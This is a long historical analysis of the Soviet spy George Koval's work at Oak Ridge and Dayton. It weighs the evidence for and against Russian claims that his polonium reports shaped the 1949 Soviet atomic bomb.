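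Lota wrote about Delmar again in an article dated July 2007 in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Defense Ministry's newspaper. If that article named Koval, the usual account is wrong, and a historian revealed the name more than three months before Putin did. Smithsonian Magazine and HistoryNet both report that Putin named him in November, but neither mentions the July article, so they are poor evidence of what it contained. Gregg Herken, a historian who has written on Oppenheimer and his colleagues, told HistoryNet that the November announcement surprised him as much as anyone. This shows only that he had not heard the name, and American historians could easily have missed an article in a Russian army newspaper.

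On November 2, 2007, Putin made Koval a Hero of the Russian Federation, the country's highest honor. Koval was dead, so Putin gave the gold star and certificate to the GRU's museum. NDTV's *There are the well-known tales of American turncoats working for the Russians* reports that Putin also drank champagne with military intelligence officials.

The Kremlin's press release claimed, among other things, that no Soviet intelligence officer except Koval got inside the secret plants. That may be literally true, but Koval was not Moscow's only source on Oak Ridge. Haynes describes Russell McNutt, an American engineer who spied for the KGB while helping to design the K-25 plant and who made several trips to Oak Ridge. McNutt does not contradict the Kremlin's claim, because he was a recruited civilian and not an officer.

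The release also said that Koval had sent Moscow descriptions of the sites and their work, along with "the processes and production volumes of the elements in question", as quoted in Robert Amsterdam's *Celebrating Russia's Most Famous Atomic Spy*. According to an American Foreign Policy Council digest, the Kremlin said he had "helped speed up considerably" the Soviet bomb. The release did not say by how many months or years. The claim about the initiator came from *Krasnaya Zvezda* and does not appear in the passages of the release quoted at the time.

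Broad's article appeared on November 12 and introduced Koval to most American readers. The US government had kept silent about him, but by 2019 its counterintelligence officials were telling his story in a spy museum at their secure headquarters.

### The case that he was decisive

The boldest claim for Koval's importance appeared in *Krasnaya Zvezda* when he received his gold star. The newspaper reported that the initiator of the first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was "prepared to the 'recipe' provided by military intelligence agent Delmar". If this is right, the test depended directly on something Koval sent. Smithsonian Magazine goes nearly as far, suggesting that he may have done more than anyone except Fuchs to help the Soviet Union catch up.

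A serious argument supports this view. The Soviet Union's first bomb was a plutonium bomb, and Koval had worked where the Americans purified polonium for such bombs. A physicist at Los Alamos could know that the bomb needed polonium without knowing how a plant produced the polonium. Kramish, who worked in another laboratory at Oak Ridge, said that Koval was "one of the very few people who had access to the entire program". The Russian government is also the only party in the dispute that can read Koval's reports, so its opinion cannot be dismissed just because it is Russian.

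A blogger whom Amsterdam quoted in 2007 also made a point that unintentionally helps the Kremlin's case. The Soviet Union had always presented the bomb as the work of its own scientists, and praising Koval takes some of the credit away from them. People are usually more believable when they admit something against their own interest, but that argument is weaker here because the GRU gained a hero while any loss of prestige fell on the scientists.

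Kramish's statement is weaker evidence that Koval's spying was decisive than Kramish's place in the story suggests, because it is about what Koval could access. Kramish was well placed to know where a health physicist could go, and he could be right about that without knowing what Koval sent to Moscow. Koval could have reported little of what he had access to.

The GRU's neglect of Koval after the war is only weak evidence that his reports were unimportant. Discharging him as a private weeks before the test would be a strange way to treat someone who had just supplied a crucial part of the bomb. However, Koval pointed out to Kramish that Fuchs, whose value nobody doubts, did not receive a very high award either, and received it only after he had left prison and was working in East Germany.

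### The case that he was useful

David Holloway, a Stanford historian who wrote a standard history of the Soviet bomb, called Koval "an enormous asset", but his explanation was more modest. He said Fuchs gave Moscow detailed information on the design of the bombs. Koval knew that polonium from Oak Ridge played some role in the bomb, which helped the Soviets connect the plants with Los Alamos. In this account, Koval's contribution was valuable because Fuchs had already supplied so much.

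Hagedorn puts it more strongly. She writes that Koval's reports on the plants and their production methods were "priceless information [that] eliminated certain time-consuming and costly experiments". That is close to the Kremlin's claim of a considerable saving of time, but it is easier to examine, since one could in principle ask which experiments the Soviets skipped. Leonardson agrees that Koval was a successful collector. He thinks Koval's knowledge of health physics also helped the Soviet program, and that his reports let Moscow corroborate what other spies had sent. (The journal states that its reviews give the author's opinion and not the government's.)

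Corroboration is valuable to an intelligence service because, as Haynes explains, a single source might exaggerate what he knows or be a double agent passing on false information. Moscow had to decide whether to spend enormous sums, in a country devastated by war, on processes that its spies said had worked in America. Koval was a particularly good check on the KGB's spies because, as Haynes notes, his service and the KGB shared little, so a mistake or deception in one network was less likely to appear in the other. This benefit depended on someone in Moscow comparing the two sets of reports.

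Hagedorn relied on GRU documents and histories for the content of Koval's reports, and Leonardson relied on Hagedorn, so their sources overlap with the Kremlin's. Their agreement that Koval was useful is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had used separate sources.

### The case that his role was inflated

Writers on the case usually cite two American books for the view that Russia exaggerated Koval's importance. They are the 2010 edition of *Spies*, by Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, and *Spying in America* (2014), by Michael Sulick, a former head of the CIA's clandestine service. Sulick connected the award with Putin's "nationalist agenda".

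Haynes accepts that Koval was a spy but doubts the extent of his contribution, which is what the award praised. He told Smithsonian Magazine that Koval was a trained professional of a kind common in fiction but rare in life, and that historians had known "next to nothing" about GRU spying on the Manhattan Project before the case came out. In the 2017 interview, he calls Koval an active source for as long as he was at the project's sites. But he adds that historians still know only a few snippets about GRU operations and aren't sure how much of the Koval story is reliable. Haynes is not a specialist on Koval's life, and he wrongly dates Koval's return to America to the late 1930s and places the Ohio site near Cincinnati. These errors don't affect his point about how little historians know of GRU operations.

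The timing of the award gives some support to suspicions about its motive. Russia was to hold parliamentary elections on December 2, 2007. Ten days after Koval's award, Russia's foreign intelligence service publicly praised George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the KGB. Russia Today had broadcast an interview with him the day before. The Associated Press wrote, in a report Ynet News published as *Russia honors Jewish Cold War spy*, that the tributes seemed aimed at boosting patriotism before the vote. HistoryNet reports two other theories, that Putin wanted to annoy the Americans and that the GRU was competing with the KGB's successors over credit for the Soviet bomb.

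The rivalry between the GRU and the KGB seems a better reason for suspicion than the 2007 election. The election could explain that year's ceremony, but Lota had published his account of Delmar five years earlier, and Koval had already received a medal. Any exaggeration probably began inside the GRU, which had reason to want a great atomic spy of its own, since Fuchs had passed to KGB control when he went to America. But a motive to exaggerate does not prove that anyone did, and Koval may have deserved his honors.

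### What the evidence is worth

Disagreement about the case's importance is to be expected because each kind of evidence covers a different part of the story. Koval's life in America is fairly well documented, but his reports are not, and their effect in Moscow is the least documented part.

The GRU's own files should be the best evidence, but they are closed, and historians know them mainly through Lota. He evidently had access, as Koval confirmed when he wrote of Lota digging in the archives. But outsiders can't tell which documents Lota left out, or whether a phrase like "recipe" comes from a wartime report, a later GRU history or Lota himself. If the newspaper's "recipe" claim came from Lota's July article, then *Krasnaya Zvezda* was only repeating him, and the book and the newspaper amount to one source.

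In the one attempt at an outside check, Holloway searched seven volumes of documents on the Soviet nuclear project for Koval's reports, an estimated one hundred pages, and found no trace of them. This is some evidence against the boldest claims, because papers that shaped the bomb would be expected to leave traces in the program's documents. The evidence isn't strong, since intelligence services commonly remove a source's name before passing material to scientists, and the GRU may have kept the originals.

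The FBI's files are much more trustworthy on the subjects they cover. The FBI had no reason to flatter the GRU, and its files corroborate Koval's identity, postings and clearance. But the interviews took place about ten years after the events, most of the names are blacked out, and the agents never obtained anything he had sent. The files therefore can't show whether he sent a lot of valuable material or very little.

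Koval's letters to Kramish are the only known first-hand testimony, and he wrote them about sixty years after he entered the United States. They seem candid about his disappointments, which reflected poorly on the GRU. The passages that Smithsonian Magazine quotes concern his travel, his discharge and his medals, not the contents of his reports. His grandniece Maya, who lived with him in his last years, said his work for the GRU was "a forbidden topic" at home. Soldatov reports that Koval told a gathering of his pupils in 2000 that he had been a spy, but no account has him claiming that he supplied the initiator.

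None of his colleagues saw him spy, but their memories are useful evidence of his character and freedom of movement. Reporters collected most of these memories after the award, when the colleagues were in their eighties and knew he had been a spy.

According to Haynes, historians know about the KGB's atomic spies from some combination of confessions, trials, documents from KGB archives and cables that American codebreakers deciphered after the war. Those cables also contain cover names that nobody has matched to a person. Koval never stood trial or confessed to American investigators, and the GRU has released far less than has leaked from the KGB. It is about as certain as claims about espionage get that he was a GRU agent with unusual access, and he likely sent useful reports. The claim that the 1949 initiator followed his instructions rests on a newspaper published by the ministry to which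 the GRU belongs.

### Where the judgments part

Although their tone suggests more disagreement, all three judgments accept that Koval was a trained agent, worked at both sites and reported to Moscow. They differ on a few matters of fact, which the GRU could probably settle by opening his file and the records of who received his reports. The answers in the table are mostly inferred from what would have to be true for each judgment to be right.

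| Question of fact | If Koval was decisive | If he was useful | If his role was inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he report on the initiator itself, or only on polonium? | On the initiator, in enough detail to copy | On polonium and its production, perhaps little more | Possibly only on polonium; Russian claims go beyond the available proof |
| Did Soviet scientists receive and use his reports? | Yes, for the 1949 bomb | Yes, alongside reports from other spies | Perhaps, but no published document shows it |
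| Did Moscow already have the same facts from Fuchs or others? | Not the essential ones | Partly, so confirmation was much of the value | Largely |
| How much time did he save? | A considerable amount | The time that some experiments would have taken | Little that anyone can demonstrate |

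## What Koval could see and what he reported

Whether George Koval could have helped the Soviet Union copy the initiator, or only told it about polonium, depends on what he could learn. The GRU's files are closed, but the publicly available official history of Dayton describes the health staff he worked with and records when the initiator work arrived. That makes it a good check on the claims Russian and American writers have made about him since 2007.

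### Why health work crossed the compartments

Health physicists had to follow radioactive material wherever it went, and with polonium they had to get especially close. Polonium gives off alpha particles, which a sheet of paper can stop, so a meter in the corridor would have detected almost nothing from the laboratory next door. The health staff had to go in, take samples, and test the people who worked there.

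Staff at Dayton mostly tested workers' urine. They began routine collection on June 1, 1944, according to the Manhattan District, gathering the polonium from each sample on a copper disc and counting how many atoms decayed. The limit was 3,000 decays a minute for a day's urine, apparently lowered from 5,000. A single result was medical information about one worker, but a few months of results, with names and workplaces attached, would have shown who handled polonium, which steps let it escape, and probably when the plant was busiest.

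Events in the spring of 1946 show how closely health data and production were connected. On April 1 Monsanto received orders to cut the limit to 500. That put more than half of the production workers over the limit, and the company sent them to the library or to clean laboratories to "cool off". Output fell by half for two months. Koval missed this because he had left the Army in February, but anyone in the health division that April could have predicted the drop without seeing any production figures.

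When Koval arrived, Captain Bernard Wolf had already introduced wider surveys of the sites. A Health Instrument Group started work in June 1945, building and repairing instruments and counting samples of every kind, and a group for unusual chemical analyses followed in July. It is unclear where in this organization Koval worked. Survey duty would have taken him through both of the main buildings, but in the instrument group he would have spent much of his time counting samples, because the growing number of urine samples "demanded nearly all this group could do".

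### Did he have "access to everything"?

Arnold Kramish, Koval's Army friend, said that Koval "had access to everything". That could be true of Oak Ridge and Dayton, where Koval worked, but it can't be literally true of the whole Manhattan Project, since he never worked at Los Alamos or Hanford.

Kramish is a better witness for Oak Ridge than for Dayton. He and Koval saw each other often at Oak Ridge, but he was there for only part of Koval's ten months. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in August 1944, the month Koval arrived, the Army moved Kramish to Philadelphia, where a laboratory accident injured him and killed two of his co-workers. He returned to Oak Ridge before going on to Los Alamos. Nothing suggests that he saw Koval at work in Dayton.

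The accounts of Koval at Oak Ridge describe his job only in general terms. Monitoring radiation across the whole complex would have varied by plant. X-10 had a reactor and a separation plant, both intensely radioactive, and needed health physicists all the time. The uranium plants handled material that was far less radioactive, and their everyday dangers were probably more chemical and electrical. Koval may well have had a pass for every plant, but he would have had much more reason to be at X-10.

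Entering a building is also different from reading its paperwork. A radiation survey can show that a room holds something strongly radioactive, roughly how much, and whether there is more of it than last month. It doesn't show how to make the porous barriers in K-25 or keep the magnets in Y-12 running. Koval could learn some of that by looking around and talking to people, and with a chemistry degree from Moscow he would have understood more than most corporals, but he would have learned far more from the drawings.

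The claim of free access is better supported at Dayton. The polonium work took place mainly in two buildings, and the staff was small. Smithsonian Magazine describes Koval as free to roam the installation, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation says he had free access to its secret facilities. The duties described in the official history fit those accounts. But a health physicist's pass would not automatically have given him access to Monsanto's central files, which a confidential secretary supervised, or to the fireproof vault for classified materials that the company built beside the playhouse in late 1945.

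Koval was a corporal and a junior member of the health staff that Wolf ran. When Monsanto's staff wrote their history in 1947, years before anyone suspected Koval, they named 24 outstanding figures at Dayton. Koval is not on the list, which includes Wolf for the health work, as well as the master carpenter, the supervisor of transportation and a captain of the guards.

In June 1946, four months after Koval's discharge, Monsanto's company physician urged the project to have a health physicist on its staff. Perhaps nobody had replaced Koval, which would fit the company's attempt to hire him. Or perhaps the physician wanted a senior specialist and didn't regard Koval as one.

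A junior post can be useful to a spy. Wolf and two other members of the health division spent about two months surveying the bomb damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The people who stayed behind presumably had more work and less supervision.

So Kramish seems to have been roughly right about Dayton, the site he knew less about, but probably too generous about the uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

### The reports attributed to him

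The table lists the Koval reports that writers on the case describe in enough detail to examine. Their descriptions all come, directly or indirectly, from Russian accounts.

| Date | Contact | Content | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1945 | Faraday | A description of three plants at Oak Ridge | Russian accounts of the GRU's material; Atomic Heritage Foundation for the contact |
| Undated | Clyde | Polonium production at Oak Ridge, and the shipment of polonium to Los Alamos | Vladimir Lota, as reported by Smithsonian Magazine |
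| December 22, 1945 | Probably Clyde | A rise in polonium output from 300 to 500 curies a month | Russian accounts of the GRU's material |
| February 13, 1946, when the GRU received it | Probably Clyde | A brief description of how Dayton made polonium | Atomic Heritage Foundation |

Faraday and Clyde are code names, and the sources differ slightly on who received what. The Atomic Heritage Foundation, which spells the first name "Farraday", says he was the contact for Oak Ridge and that Clyde met Koval regularly between 1945 and early 1946 about the work at Dayton. Lota says Clyde also handled the polonium information from Oak Ridge. Both accounts could be true if Clyde took over from Faraday before Koval moved to Dayton in June 1945. Faraday may have been Benjamin Lassen, Koval's handler in New York, but the Foundation gives only the code name. According to Lota, the information reached Moscow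 by courier, in coded cables and in the Soviet embassy's diplomatic pouch.

The report covered three plants, but Oak Ridge had four: Y-12, K-25, S-50 and X-10. If Koval did leave one out, it was probably S-50, since the Kremlin credited him with getting inside plutonium production, which suggests he reported on X-10. Moscow would still have learned from a description of the other three that the Americans were pursuing uranium and plutonium at once and using more than one method to enrich the uranium. He would have been describing K-25 just as it started up.

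The undated report is also missing a step. According to Lota, Koval told Moscow that polonium from Oak Ridge went to Los Alamos, but Monsanto first had to extract the polonium at Dayton from Oak Ridge's bismuth. Someone monitoring X-10 could have seen the bismuth leave for Ohio, but would not have needed to know where the polonium ended up. That would have been much easier to learn at Dayton. Lota may have shortened the story, or Koval may have heard about Los Alamos from a colleague at Oak Ridge. The information may also date from Koval's time at Dayton, with later accounts attaching it to Oak Ridge.

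The report of February 13, 1946 fits the American record best. In May 1945, a month before Koval arrived, Monsanto settled on bismuth as its source of polonium, then dismantled the equipment for processing the radium refinery's residues. The plant used the same production procedure from September 1945 through the end of 1946. Koval's timing therefore let him describe a method that worked, without having to guess which of several competing methods Monsanto would choose.

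But the description was brief. Monsanto's chapter on the development of its production methods is 32 pages long, and the details are in further technical reports. Koval could have outlined the steps in order and explained the purpose of each, which would have been useful to a chemist starting from nothing. A short account is unlikely to have covered the many small problems that Monsanto's staff spent two years solving.

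The exact dates are modest evidence that Lota or another Russian writer worked from a real file. Intelligence services typically write the date of receipt on incoming documents, and a later author is less likely to invent such a detail. Even if the dates are genuine, the summary of the file may be inaccurate.

### What an output figure revealed

The report of December 22, 1945 is the best one to test numerically. If the top-secret supplement with Dayton's production figures survives and the US government releases it, anyone could compare those figures with the 300 and 500 curies attributed to Koval. That comparison would be a better test than another search of the Soviet documents, because the American figures don't depend on the GRU.

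Without the supplement, the available evidence is indirect. Miller's history of the Dayton sites gives shipments of 35 curies a week by June 1945, or about 150 a month. Output would have had to double within about six months to reach 300 curies a month, and more than triple to reach 500.

Tripling output that fast is believable, since Monsanto's staff at Dayton doubled during 1945. Spending rose much less, from just under $1.0 million in 1944 to $1.13 million in 1945, so the increase in output probably didn't come only from doing more of the same work.

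The change of reactor is a better explanation. A metric ton of bismuth from X-10 contained at most about 83 curies of polonium, so 500 curies a month would have required at least six tons of bismuth. Hanford's reactors, which had taken over the irradiation in June, were much more powerful, and by the end of 1946 some of their bismuth contained more than a hundred times as much polonium per ton. The switch to Hanford would be expected to produce an increase late in 1945.

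This makes the figures plausible but doesn't prove them, because someone who knew the plant's history could have invented a plausible increase. The unit at least fits Dayton, which worked to monthly quotas, so its staff would naturally have thought in curies a month.

It is unclear how Koval got the figure. Five of the twelve steps in the production procedure were measurements of the product, so the amount made was always known, but the health division wasn't responsible for those measurements. Koval could have seen a quota, asked someone in production, or estimated the change from the amount of material coming in.

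The figure was valuable because polonium decays so quickly that a country can store only a limited amount. Eventually the stock decays as fast as new polonium arrives.

An atom with a half-life of 138 days lasts about 199 days on average (138 ÷ 0.693), or 6.5 months. The largest possible stock is the monthly output multiplied by this average lifetime, which is about 3,300 curies for an output of 500 curies a month.

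The next table assumes that there is no stock at the start, production is steady, and every curie goes into storage. In the last row, the stock starts at the limit and production then stops.

| Stock in curies | At 300 a month | At 500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| After 138 days | 980 | 1,640 |
| After one year | 1,650 | 2,750 |
| After two years | 1,910 | 3,190 |
| Limit, however long the plant runs | 1,960 | 3,270 |
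| One year after stopping at the limit | 310 | 520 |

An analyst in Moscow could have learned from this that the United States could not have more than about 3,300 curies of polonium at any time, even if it ran the plant for decades at that rate. If it closed the plant, it would have about 500 curies, or about a tenth of a gram, left after a year.

The increase from 300 to 500 a month was informative too. It raised the largest number of initiators the country could keep ready by two thirds, whatever amount each one needed. Working out the actual number would require the amount per initiator, which Koval wouldn't necessarily have known, although the Soviets might have learned it from someone else.

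The timing also mattered, because a plant that existed only to finish the war could have slowed down after Japan surrendered in August 1945. According to this report, the plant was producing much more four months later, so it was reasonable to conclude that the Americans intended to keep making bombs. That conclusion was correct, since a preliminary design for a larger polonium plant already existed by the end of October 1945.

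The limit is an upper bound on initiators, not an estimate of how many bombs existed, and a shortage of plutonium could have kept the number of bombs much lower. Not all of the polonium went into weapons, because late in 1945 Dayton's chemists started making neutron sources for research laboratories elsewhere in the country. Some polonium would also have decayed in transit or been lost in processing, so the real stock was probably well below 3,300 curies.

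### The initiator came to Dayton after he left

The calculation uses only facts about polonium, but the boldest claim about Koval concerns the initiator, the device that contained the polonium. The dates cast serious doubt on that claim.

Los Alamos was still making the initiators in 1945, according to the Manhattan District. That September, when Koval was already in Ohio, production of initiators for plutonium bombs moved to a new laboratory, also at Los Alamos. This casts doubt on Smithsonian Magazine's suggestion that Dayton may have been his most damaging posting because the initiator went into production there.

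The transfer to Dayton came later and took longer than the usual "moved in 1946" implies. The first written hint of it dates from April 1946. In June, Monsanto sent three men to Los Alamos for a few days to see how big the job was, and they reported that each worker would need several weeks of training. The same three went again in August for about six weeks and brought back the shop drawings and practical knowledge needed to plan production.

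On September 6 a caller from Oak Ridge asked how soon Dayton could start. Monsanto replied that it could probably start in late spring of 1947. The Army pressed for an earlier date, but Charles Allen Thomas of Monsanto refused to begin until engineers had made the process much less dangerous. The first group of trainees left for Los Alamos on November 6, and construction of a building for the work was authorized on December 4.

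The Manhattan District's summary describes the transfer as almost accomplished by December 31, 1946. That seems generous, since construction of the building had begun less than four weeks earlier and a second group of trainees had left only the day before. Manufacture at Dayton most likely began in 1947. Either way, Koval had left the Army months before the drawings arrived.

The August trip is the strongest evidence against the idea that Koval copied the initiator at Dayton. Monsanto's men had security clearances, official permission and long experience with polonium, but still had to spend six weeks at Los Alamos learning how to make the device. If the instructions had been available in Dayton during Koval's time there, the company wouldn't have needed to send anyone.

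He may still have known something about it. Three of the project's leaders had visited Los Alamos in 1943 to learn what it required, and a chemist from Los Alamos came to Dayton that October to explain the specifications. Wolf and two senior chemists visited Los Alamos again in February 1946 to study its equipment for handling radioactive material safely, but Koval was discharged that month, so it was probably too late for him to learn much from them. People who understood the purpose of the work were around, and some may have talked.

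Koval could also have inferred the polonium's purpose from other work at the site. Dayton's chemists had been trying to make neutron sources from polonium since 1944, and the health division had to protect people from neutrons as well as from polonium. A trained chemist who saw both, and who knew that Los Alamos was the customer, could have guessed that the polonium was meant to supply neutrons. The United States kept polonium's role in the bomb classified until the 1960s, so even this guess would have been secret information.

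Koval could have reported that the material was polonium, how it was produced and on what scale, and probably its general purpose. To report the initiator's design, he would have needed a source at Los Alamos or a design document that had reached Ohio, and no published account describes either. The Russian newspaper's claim that the Soviet initiator followed his "recipe" is easier to believe if the recipe was for polonium. That would match the report of February 13, 1946, and a journalist could easily have confused the device with the material inside it. The match would not show whether Soviet chemists used the report.

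The job that Koval turned down in February 1946 also looks more valuable in light of these dates. If he had accepted it and passed the background check, he would have been working at Dayton six months later, when his colleagues brought back the drawings for the initiator.

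## Whether his reports shortened the Soviet bomb program

George Koval's description of how Dayton made polonium reached the GRU in February 1946, three and a half years before the first Soviet atomic test. This or any other report of his could have brought the test forward only if Moscow did not already have the information, the GRU passed it to the scientists, the scientists used it, and it concerned a step that was holding up the rest of the program. Finishing any other step early would only have meant waiting for the slow one.

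Even excellent intelligence can fail to shorten a bomb program. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that a uranium bomb was possible. David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. Stalin did not order a uranium project until September 1942.

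Soviet physicists lost time on the hydrogen bomb by using American ideas. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), they worked until early 1954 on a version of an early American design that could not be made practical. Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, had reported on such designs in good faith, before the Americans knew that the designs would not work.

### What Moscow already knew

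Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, first saw the foreign intelligence in late 1942. *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия* (Zhang, 2023), a study of how intelligence contributed to the first Soviet nuclear weapons, describes what arrived and when. The table compares Zhang's account and what Holloway says about Fuchs with the reports that Russian accounts attribute to Koval.

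| Subject | What Moscow had from others | What Koval reportedly sent |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Diffusion as the leading method, January 1943; electromagnetic separation, January 1944 | A description of three Oak Ridge plants, early 1945 |
| Plutonium and reactors | The discovery of plutonium, late 1942; drawings and test records from the first American reactor, mid-1944 | X-10, presumably one of the three plants |
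| Design of the plutonium bomb | Fuchs's detailed description | The disputed "recipe" for the initiator |
| Polonium production | Nothing in Zhang's account | Dayton's output, December 1945; its method, February 1946 |

Koval's Oak Ridge report probably contained little new science. The GRU had sent in two important sets of papers in June and July 1944. The first included precise equipment drawings and operating instructions from the Chicago reactor. The second mentioned a new American reactor called Clinton, the X-10 plutonium reactor at Oak Ridge, which had started up on November 4, 1943. The GRU had therefore already reported on X-10 when Koval arrived at Oak Ridge in August 1944.

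The GRU also had a source on diffusion. John Earl Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Clarence Hiskey, a chemist, worked on the process at Columbia University and then moved to the project's laboratory in Chicago. After the FBI saw him meeting a GRU officer, the Army called up his reserve commission and sent him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. Fuchs had also worked on diffusion at Columbia, and Russell McNutt had helped design K-25. From inside Oak Ridge, Koval could add that the plants existed, how large they were and whether they worked. This was useful intelligence, but a physicist trying to build a diffusion plant needed the kind of detail that Fuchs and McNutt handled.

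It is harder to argue that Koval's reports mattered for the initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction, because Los Alamos designed it and Moscow had four spies there. Fuchs supplied what Holloway calls a rather detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which would probably have covered the initiator and the material in it. Oscar Seborer also passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

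HistoryNet suggests that Koval's news about Dayton would have given Moscow an idea of which element the initiator needed. That could be true only if his news came before the descriptions from Los Alamos. Zhang writes that within about three months of the July 1945 test, Soviet intelligence had established that the bomb used plutonium and how it was detonated. The two dated reports on Dayton came later, in December 1945 and February 1946. Koval's undated report on polonium at Oak Ridge could have been earlier. If the GRU received it in 1944 or early 1945, HistoryNet may be right.

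Polonium production is the subject on which Koval is most likely to have told Moscow something new. Los Alamos received its polonium already purified, so its scientists had little reason to know how Monsanto made it. A chemist there could have heard about the process from a visitor, but no published account describes Fuchs or the other spies reporting it.

### Whether the reports reached the scientists

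Early in the war, the Soviet intelligence services kept nearly all their atomic material to themselves. Zhang thinks this seriously delayed the start of the project, since even Stalin did not know the details. The restriction ended in October 1942. On November 27 Vyacheslav Molotov, one of Stalin's closest deputies, called Kurchatov to Moscow and gave him the intelligence to analyze. From then on Kurchatov reviewed what the services collected and told them what he wanted next. By the time Koval started reporting from Oak Ridge, GRU agents' reports had an established route to the head of the project.

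A report that traveled by this route should have left documents behind. Holloway found none in the seven published volumes he searched, but he could not have searched the whole collection. HistoryNet printed his remark in March 2008, and Zhang lists twelve books in the collection, published between 1998 and 2010, three of them in 2008 or later.

Zhang did have the whole set, and his study doesn't mention Koval or polonium. This adds only a little to Holloway's negative result, because the study covers the entire Soviet program in fifteen pages and hardly deals with the initiator, so Zhang may not have been looking. Several of the 1945 reports he describes have no named source, and one of them could be Koval's.

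The published volumes include GRU papers from 1944, so a blanket exclusion of GRU material can't explain Koval's absence from them. The Russian government may have withheld anything on polonium because it concerned a working part of a bomb, and a government can have good reason to keep such details secret for a very long time. This explanation fits the Oak Ridge report of early 1945 less well, because a general description of the American plants seems no more sensitive than the published documents on diffusion and electromagnetic separation that Zhang cites at length.

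The Oak Ridge report also had no obvious effect on Soviet plans. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin to expand the Soviet project, but according to Holloway they wanted only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. News in early 1945 that the Americans had built three enormous plants might have prompted a much larger request. Kurchatov also made the design of a diffusion plant a top priority that May. That would fit with news that K-25 had started production, but he had already called diffusion the most promising method in the summer of 1943, when Koval was still at the Citadel.

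### The "recipe" and the bomb of 1949

The best argument that Soviet scientists used Koval's information starts from the design of their first bomb. Yulii Khariton, its chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. The historian Robert Norris calls the Soviet bomb a carbon copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Holloway thinks the copy was probably not exact, since an exact one would have cost more.

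The American bomb needed polonium, so a Soviet copy presumably did too, and the Soviets had to produce it in time for the test. Even a brief description of how a working plant made polonium would have been useful. Soviet chemists could have learned from it which starting material the Americans had chosen after trying an alternative, and avoided trying the alternative themselves.

*Krasnaya Zvezda* goes further, claiming that the initiator itself followed Koval's "recipe". The sentence that Smithsonian Magazine quotes from the newspaper doesn't mention a laboratory, a process or a date, so it can't be compared with the history of Soviet polonium work. To test the claim, a historian would need to know when Soviet chemists first purified polonium, what they made it from, and whether they changed their method after February 1946. If they had already chosen Dayton's method by then, the recipe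 at most confirmed their choice. A switch to Dayton's method that spring would be strong evidence for the claim, at least as it applies to polonium.

The Soviet chemists might not have known whether Koval's reports shortened the program. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from. He shared some of it with Khariton, but many scientists believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and they admired Kurchatov for his scientific intuition. A chemist who received an outline of the Dayton process could have taken it for that other group's work. Koval's absence from scientists' memoirs is therefore little evidence that his reports did not help.

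Russian intelligence stories of this kind warrant some caution. In the early 1990s, KGB officers published memoirs about a Los Alamos spy called Perseus, and some students of the subject believed them. According to *Project SOLO and Seborers*, an article in the CIA's journal, deciphered Soviet cables released in 1995 showed that Perseus was disinformation. The KGB invented him, not the GRU, and Koval certainly existed. But the case shows that official or semi-official accounts have deliberately misrepresented who supplied atomic secrets, and the recipe claim is also about who supplied them.

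Russian intelligence officials have not always exaggerated their role. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reports that Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a deputy head of the foreign intelligence service, acknowledged the KGB's help but insisted that Soviet physicists did most of the work. He said an atomic bomb was not something a person could "look at and copy, just like that". He had a reason to play down the KGB's role, because he was also denying a report that a leading Western scientist had given it secrets. But he was right that the bomb couldn't simply be copied. Soviet laboratories tested what the spies sent, and in Holloway's account the scientists often had to redo the work because they couldn't cite espionage as evidence. The intelligence might spare them some dead ends, but they still had to learn to make what it described.

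### Did Koval turn Kurchatov toward plutonium?

Owen Pagano's thesis makes a different claim, that one of Koval's reports led Kurchatov to choose plutonium. If so, this would be a much larger contribution than a method for making polonium, because Koval would have influenced the direction of the whole program.

Early Soviet work on plutonium did not depend on anything Koval could have known. By March 1943 Kurchatov had written a memorandum on how plutonium forms in a reactor to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official responsible for the project. Koval had then been in the US Army for about a month and had not yet entered the college program that eventually led him to Oak Ridge. In April, Soviet intelligence collected more on plutonium at Kurchatov's request, and he checked the information with his own calculations. By July he had put plutonium among the project's priorities, beside uranium.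 His laboratory's program for 1944 included making plutonium and studying its properties. This account of the Soviet work comes from Zhang's summary of the published memoranda.

Pagano may mean only that Koval later helped steer the Soviet program toward plutonium over uranium. The 1943 memoranda don't rule that out, since Kurchatov was still pursuing both materials, and in May 1945 he still gave priority to the uranium enrichment plant. Zhang attributes the later preference to Soviet agents' reports that the plutonium bomb weighed the same as the uranium bomb but was far more powerful and efficient. Koval, as a health physicist at Oak Ridge, probably would not have known that, though a spy at Los Alamos would have.

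It is also doubtful that Kurchatov ever made a single choice between uranium and plutonium. Holloway says the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every path at once. He thinks that if it had obtained enough highly enriched uranium earlier, its first bomb would have been a simpler, gun-type uranium bomb. Plutonium came first largely because the Soviet reactor produced its material before the enrichment plants did.

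For the same reason, Koval's information on the uranium plants can't have contributed much to the test of August 1949. Holloway dates the first Soviet highly enriched uranium to 1951. Zhang mentions a first batch in 1947, presumably a very small one, and dates the electromagnetic plant's first month of output to December 1950. Even if Koval's description of K-25 and Y-12 had saved the enrichment program a year, the bomb tested in 1949 would not have been ready any sooner.

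### What held the program back

The Soviet program's main worry in 1945 was uranium. Every reactor needed tons of it, and Holloway says that in August the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get it. They knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and a mine in Czechoslovakia that would not yield much. They did not find large deposits until 1946, in the Soviet zone of Germany. The Americans never faced a shortage this serious because they could buy rich ore from the Belgian Congo.

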